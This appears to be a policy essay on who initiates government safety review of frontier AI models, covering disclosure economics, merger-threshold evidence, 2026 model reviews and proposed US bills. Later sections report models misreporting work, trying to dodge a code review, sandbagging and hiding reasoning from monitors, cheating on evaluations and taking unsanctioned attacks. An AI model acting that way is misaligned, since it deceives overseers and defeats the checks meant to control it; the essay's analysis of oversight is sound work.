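Some economists have argued that customers' suspicions can lead nearly every company to come forward. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples, where only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may not lie but may say nothing. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. If he says there are at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. He can't gain by being vague, so he gives the true number.

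In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion, in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses which facts to show a buyer or regulator. If communication costs nothing and the buyer or regulator can tell when something is missing, their best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavorable. The company's best reply is to disclose everything. On this view, a law against lying is enough to bring about most disclosure, and a duty to disclose adds little.

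Applied to AI, Grossman and Milgrom's argument is that the developer of the safest model would submit it so that customers don't confuse it with worse ones. Customers would then think less of the remaining models, so the developer of the next safest would submit too, and so on until only the worst model was left. The inequality also predicts that developers of the riskiest products don't submit them, but on Grossman and Milgrom's argument, developers hold back very few products, and everyone can tell that those are the riskiest because they weren't submitted.

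Developers of engineered crops, nearly all of whom consult the FDA voluntarily, fit this argument fairly well, but frontier AI developers fit it less well. A customer often can't find out whether the government tested a particular model, and the White House hasn't named the companies taking part in its framework. Customers also may not care much, since much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Banks and hospitals might care more because they are likely targets.

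Skeptical regulators also need some way to act on their suspicions, which the FDA has and CAISI doesn't.

### When outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to withhold, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news.

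Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the seller hasn't counted them. A silent seller may be hiding a poor box or may not have counted, and uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. Buyers who weigh up both possibilities will pay for about 41 apples, so a seller who has counted fewer than that does better by saying nothing. If buyers think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the seller hasn't counted, the cutoff falls to about 24, which still lets many sellers with poor boxes gain by staying silent.

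*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example in which a seller's quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one.

Under voluntary review of AI, officials can't easily tell why a developer submitted nothing this year, which is a serious problem. The developer may have no new frontier model, may have one it considers below the threshold, or may be hiding one. Officials who treated every silent company as suspect would mostly be wrong. The secrecy of the federal framework makes silence even easier to excuse, because a developer can plausibly say it didn't know its model was covered. A developer can also choose not to test for a dangerous ability, and then it truthfully has no bad result to report.

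Dye's argument implies that the remedy is to reduce outsiders' doubt about whether a company has anything to disclose. A register of large training runs would partly reduce that doubt without revealing what any model can do.

### How companies' choices shape a regulator's mistakes

Companies also choose when to submit, and this affects how often the regulator makes the wrong decision. Carpenter, one of the skeptics about an FDA for AI, studied this problem with the political scientist Michael Ting in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). They start by observing that regulators rarely pick their own cases. Companies decide what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will do, so the cases it receives aren't a random sample.

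In their model, a company is unsure of its product's quality but knows more about it than the regulator does. The company can run up to two experiments, whose results everyone sees, and after each one it can submit the product or give up. The regulator approves or rejects a submitted product, using a higher standard than the company's own.

Some invented figures that fit the model show where the mistakes come from. A product's quality is the chance, between 0 and 1, that an experiment succeeds. Before any experiments, the better kind of product has an expected quality of 3/7, as if it had succeeded in 3 of 7 earlier trials, and the worse kind has 2/7. The regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.44. One success raises the estimates to 4/8 (0.5) and 3/8 (0.375). Only the better kind now meets the standard, but the regulator can't tell the two apart.

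If both kinds are equally common at first, the better kind makes up 60 per cent of products with one success, because it succeeds more often. The average quality of these products is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.45, which is just high enough for the regulator to approve them all, and 40 per cent of its approvals are mistakes. If only 30 per cent of products were of the better kind at first, the average would be about 0.42. The regulator would then have to reject at least some submissions to discourage the worse kind, and would reject good products as well.

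Companies with the best private information and good early results tend to submit first, while the others run more experiments or give up. The regulator can deter the worst products but can't reliably screen out those just below its standard.

A less obvious result is that making it cheaper to apply should reduce bad approvals. When applying is expensive, the regulator takes an application as a sign that the company believes in its product, so it approves more readily and lets more bad products through.

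Carpenter and Ting tested some of these predictions on FDA decisions. They counted an approval as a likely mistake if, for example, the FDA later had to add serious warnings to the label or another developed country withdrew the drug. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, more experienced companies had fewer likely mistakes, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite for drugs with short development times, but the evidence for this was mixed. In the label data, the effect was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

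Carpenter and Ting used a 1992 law that let the FDA charge fees and hire more reviewers to test their prediction about the cost of applying. The FDA estimated at the time that companies might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale, so faster review was worth far more to them than the fee. Shorter review times went with fewer likely mistakes, but the link was significant on only one of the two measures. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that something else, such as better detection of hazards before approval, could explain the improvement.

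Carpenter and Ting's model is probably more useful for AI than these tests. It implies that a low rate of bad results among submitted AI systems could mean that AI systems are safe or that developers submit mainly the safe ones. Drug companies are selective too. Of 16,723 drugs in Carpenter and Ting's data that reached human trials, companies submitted only 2,789 to the FDA. But a company can't sell a drug without submitting it, while a developer can release an AI system without submitting it. Carpenter and Ting also assume that everyone sees the results of experiments, while a developer can keep its own test results private.

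### What companies did after the merger threshold rose

US merger law provides unusually good evidence of what companies do when they no longer have to notify the government. Before 1976, companies that expected a legal challenge sometimes completed "midnight mergers" quietly and then dragged out the litigation, because courts find it hard to separate companies that have already combined. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to report larger deals to the government and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them.

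Small deals were exempt from reporting on the assumption that they seldom harm competition, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) describes. The cutoff was at first about $10 million to $15 million, and it rose to $50 million in 2001. Deals below the cutoff remained as open to challenge as before, so the change affected only what companies had to report.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this jump as a natural experiment. In a sample of more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, he compared deals that the change exempted with larger deals that companies still had to report. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. An economic boom or a change of president should affect all these groups, but the new threshold should mainly affect newly exempt deals between competitors.

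Notifications fell by 70 per cent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Among newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors then rose sharply compared with other mergers, while the larger deals showed no such gap. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies attempting mergers they would otherwise have avoided. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the change affected over $50 billion of output in ten years.

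This fits the inequality well, because the companies that responded most had the most to fear from a review. It is also discouraging for anyone who would rely on call-in powers alone, because officials could still investigate any of these deals but almost never did once companies stopped reporting them.

How much harm followed is less clear. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the threshold changed companies' behavior but points out that Wollmann identified competitors by broad industry codes, which companies can share without competing for the same customers. Some of the extra mergers may have been harmless deals that became cheaper to complete, and Wollmann says that his results don't show whether the higher threshold was a mistake. Stapp adds that the government blocked few mergers even before the change, about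 13 a year, compared with 9 afterwards. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wollmann (2018) notes in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, companies usually restructure a challenged deal rather than abandon it.

A later study of kidney dialysis clinics partly answers Stapp. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and worsened care, as measured by hospitalizations and deaths. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million. Dialysis is a favorable case for this argument because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so even a small merger can leave them with little choice.

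### Keeping deals small, or keeping them quiet

Companies can also adjust a deal to avoid a notification threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold. The contracts for these deals also tended to give the parties more room to assign a lower value.

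Whether a company must report an acquisition depends largely on what the reporting threshold counts, and also on the buyer's legal form. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) reports that many unreported acquisitions by the largest technology companies would have been reportable if the rules had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments tied to milestones. According to *Private Equity Stealth Rollups in Anesthesiology*, buyers backed by private equity face looser reporting requirements than those backed by public companies because of how they structure their investments.

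Some companies also keep exempt deals quiet so that officials don't hear about them another way. Lawyers warn clients that a public announcement can attract attention. Wollmann found that deals with disclosed and undisclosed values moved together before 2001, but by 2011 the undisclosed ones had increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to the disclosed ones. A separate rule requires companies to tell investors about acquisitions above 10 per cent of their assets, and the share of deals between competitors falls sharply at that threshold, according to a summary of related work by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. These companies seem to worry that officials will read what they tell investors.

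### How an AI developer could stay below a threshold

AI rules can set their thresholds by computing power, money or capability, and a developer could avoid each in a different way.

| Threshold | How a developer could stay below it | Would the model be less dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Train slightly less, or shift work to stages the rule doesn't count | Hardly |
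| The company's spending or revenue | Train the model in a separate company, or classify some costs differently | No |
| Measured capability | Make the model worse at the tested task | Yes, at that task |
| Measured capability | Test the model half-heartedly | No |

The computing power used in training is the closest equivalent to the value of a merger. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could get under the EU threshold by using 10 per cent less training data, probably with little effect on performance. This would help only developers near the threshold, since a company using ten times as much computing power would have to give up far more. But as algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model each year while staying below a fixed threshold.

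Arguments over a spending threshold would be about accounting. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed experiments, researchers' pay and chips the company already owned, much as merger officials have to decide whether to count debt. California reduces the incentive to split up a company by counting affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold.

A capability threshold is more attractive because a developer that avoids review by deliberately making its model worse at hacking has partly achieved the rule's purpose. But the developer may only make the model look worse, for example by giving testers a version that underperforms or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Keeping the threshold secret, as under Executive Order 14409, makes it hard for developers to aim just below it.

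Avoidance would be harder to detect in AI than in mergers. Kepler and his colleagues could see the cluster of deals below the threshold because companies complete thousands of deals a year. Developers release far fewer frontier models and often don't publish how much computing power they used. Two or three models just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence, so officials would need the developers' training plans to tell whether they had changed a model's size to avoid review.

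## Which AI systems go unreviewed when developers choose what to submit?

Public records show that the US or British government had access to at least five leading AI models before their release in 2026. Anthropic made three and OpenAI made two. Both governments also tested Chinese models that nobody had submitted, but only after the public could use them.

### The public record for 2026

Much of what outsiders know comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes UK AISI's own summary of its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and an earlier card from February, apparently for Opus 4.6, also cover the institute's work.

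WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the US government's review of GPT-5.6 concerned cybersecurity, but OpenAI's preview for officials may have involved much less than a full test. Two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the "alpha testers" with full access to the model's cyber capabilities. Most of the other entries in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI publications.

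| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | When the US or UK government had access | Who tested or saw it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February | Closed | Before release | UK AISI: alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Spring, to selected partners | Closed | Timing unclear | UK AISI: cyber |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring | Closed | Timing unclear | UK AISI: cyber |
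| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring | Open | After release | CAISI: general ability and cyber; UK AISI: cyber |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Closed | Before release | UK AISI: cyber, autonomy, safeguards and alignment; US government: safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | Open | After release | CAISI: general ability and cyber; UK AISI: cyber |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | Closed | About a month before release | US government: cyber |
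| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July, online | Open | After the online launch, before the weights were due | CAISI and UK AISI: cyber |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | Closed | Before release | UK AISI: cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Closed | Before release | US government and UK AISI: cyber |

Developers write system cards themselves, so the claims in them call for some caution. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared the Fable 5 card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). UK AISI's involvement is easier to believe than most claims in a card, because the institute publishes under its own name and would presumably object if a company invented a test.

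Governments had documented pre-release access to half of the ten models in the table, or 70 per cent if UK AISI also got Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before release. Two of the five developers provided that access. These shares are probably too high, because the table includes a model only if a government saw it at some point.

The table leaves out Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, xAI's Grok 4.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. These eight count as unknown rather than unreviewed, so adding them gives a range.

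| Coverage | Documented cases only | If every unclear or unknown case was also reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| By model | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| By developer | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The range is too wide to support many conclusions. Some of the unknown cases may well be unannounced reviews, since Google DeepMind and xAI have agreements with CAISI, and NIST gave the number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May without naming the models. Even the higher figure for developers does not include DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot. Chinese officials had probably tested those companies' public chatbots before launch, but mainly to check what they say.

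### Developers without an agreement

Meta is the most prominent American developer without an announced CAISI agreement. UK AISI announced an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and has described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its published updates announce nothing similar with Meta. Meta may still have shown its models to the US or UK government privately, so the lack of announced agreements does not establish that its models went untested.

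A smaller developer could remain outside the arrangement because it doesn't realize it has anything to submit. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly appears as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that builds a better coding assistant and never tests it for hacking could therefore cross the threshold in Executive Order 14409 unintentionally and not know to ask officials about it.

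Chinese developers are a harder case because some disagree with holding models back. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. A developer that believes this has little reason to give a foreign government a month with an unreleased model. The US government could restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States, but people elsewhere could still download them.

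A review of an open-weight model can miss risks even when the developer cooperates, because other people can change the model afterward. In October, UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models that tested a safeguard in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do. A government that had tested only the filtered version would know little about what the altered copies could do. These models are also far more specialized than general-purpose chatbots, so a review limited to frontier models would probably exclude them.

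### When the tested version is not the released one

Anthropic gave UK AISI "early checkpoints" of Mythos 5, copies of the model saved before it was finished. The institute found that they performed much like the older Mythos Preview. The checkpoints completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview, but never completed one on a simulated industrial control system, where Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10.

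Anthropic's own tests of the finished model gave somewhat different results. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. These tests measure different skills, so both results could be right. But the checkpoints may also have been weaker than the finished model, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference that would explain.

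Early access still has the advantage of giving the developer time to act on what testers find, so a government that wants both that time and accurate results has to test a model twice.

Products also change after release. By 11 June, two days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had changed how one of its safeguards worked. The safeguard limited help with building rival AI models, so the change probably mattered little for national security. OpenAI's changes to the Astra family were more substantial. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra's release. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

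Dots are hard to cover under any system that reviews models. The underlying model was already public, so there may have been no new model to submit. But an agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that runs only when asked a question, and a test of Astra in August might not have covered continuous operation.

### Access that comes too late

Before a model's release, outside testers have had anywhere from no access to more than 20 working days. The US government's month with GPT-5.6 is therefore long by industry standards. UK AISI seems to have had less time with Fable 5.

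A short test can easily underestimate a model. UK AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so the usual limits on computing affect how capable a model appears. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff can't simply trust the scores.

The public may have to wait even longer for the results. On 28 September, 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that the model carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organizations install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI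 had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test, so customers would not have had quite the same system. Customers deciding whether to use Astra in its first weeks did not know the results, though OpenAI may have known them much earlier.

### Risks and governments left out

CAISI's agreements concern national security, and most of the tests in the table were about hacking. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions the models receive in its own app. These are the kinds of harm an ordinary user is most likely to encounter, but they are outside the remit of the government testers who had early access.

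Even within national security, attention has been uneven. Anthropic's least certain judgment about Mythos 5 was that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, which it called "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In describing the biology red-teaming exercises, Anthropic names its own staff and a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte. CAISI has worked on biology too, and an earlier card from Anthropic, apparently for Opus 4.5, lists biology red-teaming with the center. But under the executive order, only cyber capability makes a model a covered frontier model.

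Developers also choose which governments to work with. In spring 2026 the European Commission was still waiting for access to Mythos, while UK AISI had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview by 20 April. The Commission could not yet enforce its power to demand access, and the EU had no institute with UK AISI's record of working with Mythos's developer.

Smaller countries have less to bargain with. TechCentral, a South African news site, complains that African governments have no say in which models reach their markets. Some governments instead get information from other governments. UK AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Shared findings cover only the models and questions that the government sharing them chose to examine.

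### Harm before release

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the Anthropic card describes several things that went wrong. In one case, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, to avoid a second review, it tried to claim that a person had written its code. Anthropic gave these examples to show why the model could not yet replace its researchers. None of them sounds disastrous, but in the second the model tried to get around one of the company's own controls, and the public learned about it only when Anthropic published the card on launch day.

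The staff also used Mythos 5, then unreleased, to translate prompts for safety evaluations and to strengthen the software that runs some of Anthropic's tests. If the model did this work badly, the mistakes could affect later systems too, a concern close to Kwon and Casper's.

A model can also be stolen before it is released, or if it never is, because its weights exist from the end of training. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, though it doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritizing this. A government that doesn't review a model until launch may not know for months that there is something worth stealing.

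Under the executive order's timing, a release-based trigger can miss a developer's internal use of a model. Suppose a developer lets its staff use a new model from 15 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 June. The government's 30 days could begin on 2 May, after employees had been using the model for 48 days. If the developer kept the model for itself, the 30 days would never begin.

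In July 2026, unreleased models reached outside organizations' systems during testing. OpenAI then introduced much stricter controls on internal work with Astra. It encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored every use that involved tools, with staff on call to stop the work if necessary. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use and restricted access at first, then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these conditions.

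This is effectively an internal approval requirement. Unlike most government reviews, it begins at about the right time, but OpenAI wrote the tests, decided whether the model had passed, and had a strong commercial interest in using its best model as soon as possible.

OpenAI's own results show why a second opinion would help. Its monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI gave several models instructions about the form of this reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of medium length, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over its visible reasoning could more easily hide something in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, Astra succeeded, even against monitors designed to detect this.

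OpenAI emphasizes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, although a model that evades monitors better might also be flagged less often. Government testers have the same problem, since a model that can deliberately underperform in OpenAI's tests could presumably do so in CAISI's.

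Lawmakers have also found internal use difficult to cover. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems offered to others, and only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model. The bill would also exclude new models, because the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. California's SB 53 does better because its reporting duties extend to internal use.

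Voluntary cooperation sometimes gives governments more access to a company than these laws do. UK AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to find weaknesses, and it published early lessons in July. This is some of the most useful work any government does on internal deployment, but it depends on companies letting the team in.

Earlier government testing would also bring risks. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI, AI agents took what the institute called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. If governments test more models before release, often with the safeguards removed, they will need containment at least as good as the developers'.

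### Have companies kept their promises?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised, among other things, to be open about how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them and that UK AISI was among the model's testers.

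Google's answer didn't fully address the complaint. A company can truthfully say that a government tested its model even if the government got access only after the launch. A promise to involve outside testers is hard to enforce, or even to criticize precisely, unless the company specifies when they will get the model.

Anthropic promised earlier access after the suspension of Fable 5, but that promise has a similar weakness. It covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic will presumably decide which models qualify. Anthropic also did not give a number of days. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated the same day, says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, so Sonnet 5 seems to fall outside the promise.

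The exception is reasonable, because a tester with limited staff should spend its time on the most capable models. Anthropic has also gone beyond the promise, since UK AISI tested Opus 5 even though it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic described Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, as advancing the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. A company and a government could disagree about whether that counts as an advance relevant to national security.

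### Is voluntary access better than a law could secure?

Defenders of voluntary review can fairly say that it produced results years before any law did. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the European Commission had not announced any under its new powers by early December.

Voluntary access can also involve more than handing over a model without its safeguards. Anthropic let UK AISI decide which cyber capabilities to test in Mythos 5. The company has also promised the US government technical staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. A law could require a company to hand over a model and its source code, but requiring the company's engineers to be helpful would be much harder.

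Some evidence suggests that the cooperation improves the products. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which followed two years of testing, said that safeguards were improving and that UK AISI was working with companies to strengthen them. It can't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute, since developers had their own reasons to make their models harder to misuse. The report also said that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

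The table supports the claim about depth better than the one about breadth. The most detailed record, for Mythos 5, covers several kinds of risk and includes results that were not especially flattering to Anthropic. But every documented case of access before release comes from the two companies that volunteered first. The later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have changed this, but that is difficult to confirm because the system is voluntary and most reviews are private.

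Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects prestige to draw more developers into testing, because being tested would show that a company's models are at the frontier. TechCentral contrasts this with the view of Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, who points out that international standards for banking and money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Prestige may be enough for a company that wants American banks and agencies as customers, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer that publishes its model weights on principle.

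A law would not necessarily end the cooperation, either. Drug companies, for example, can still ask to meet FDA staff before they apply for approval. But developers might start doing only what the law required, especially if officials could use anything they learned to block a release.

Anthropic, which accounts for more of the documented reviews than any other developer, wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It has a commercial reason for this, since giving the government early access takes time and staff, and a rival without an agreement doesn't have to provide it.

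## Which proposals would change who starts the review, and how do they compare?

Two bills before the US Congress would make developers submit powerful models to a government tester before release. Most other proposals leave testing to private evaluators or the companies themselves, and some of them let the government step in if a model looks seriously dangerous. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

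### Bills that send models to a government tester

In June, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

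MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes the main terms. The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models together with the NSA and others. A developer would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

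The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend that once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without them, which is a form of deemed clearance. Unlike the executive order, the bill would make the developer wait for one of these outcomes.

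Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing more than a year earlier in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests. Developers of "advanced" AI systems, which the bill defines by the computing power used in training, would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

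This ban applies only to developers that don't take part or don't provide what officials request. The department would have to give each participant a formal report on the risks it found, but a model would not have to pass the review, and the department could not block one that did badly. Apparently, a developer could launch a model the day after receiving a report of serious risks.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers, but predicts that compulsory disclosure backed by fines will turn into active regulation. That seems likely, because within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements, and consider nationalization as one option.

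### Private evaluators, with the government in reserve

The *FRONTIER Act* would not require developers to submit models to the government. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place greater duties on larger developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
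|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register with the Commerce Department and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety work continuously |

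These "independent verification organizations" would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

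The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

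The bill's coverage could shrink over time because officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even as better algorithms let developers train equally dangerous models below it.

Anthropic has proposed something similar in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress. The bill gives no agency statutory power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a June essay for a federal agency like the FAA that would have that power, TechCentral reports.

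Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which developers would test their own models and publish safety plans, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review them. The draft builds on Anthropic's June policy framework, which would apply only to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

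The evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of damage on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

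The government would probably have failed this test with Fable 5, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything the jailbreak produced. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it can also fairly complain that it lost its main new product within hours, without a hearing.

### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July. He wants a standards body like Finra, the private, industry-funded organization that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities.

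According to TechCentral, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would also cover open-weight and foreign models, but not start-ups or academic systems.

The second stage would be a stricter approval requirement than anything in the bills, because a model would have to pass the tests. However, Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory, and the companies paying for the body might not push for a quick decision. Compulsory tests would presumably also need a law.

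The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. OpenAI has since gone further and called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in September. That position is compatible with most of these proposals, including those without government testing.

### The Senate talks and the case for self-policing

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. According to Reuters' sources, cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in court.

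The negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and that choice largely determines who starts the review. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. A duty of care might persuade a developer to ask for a government test so it could later show it had been careful. The duty would not start a review by itself, because courts usually apply such duties after something has gone wrong.

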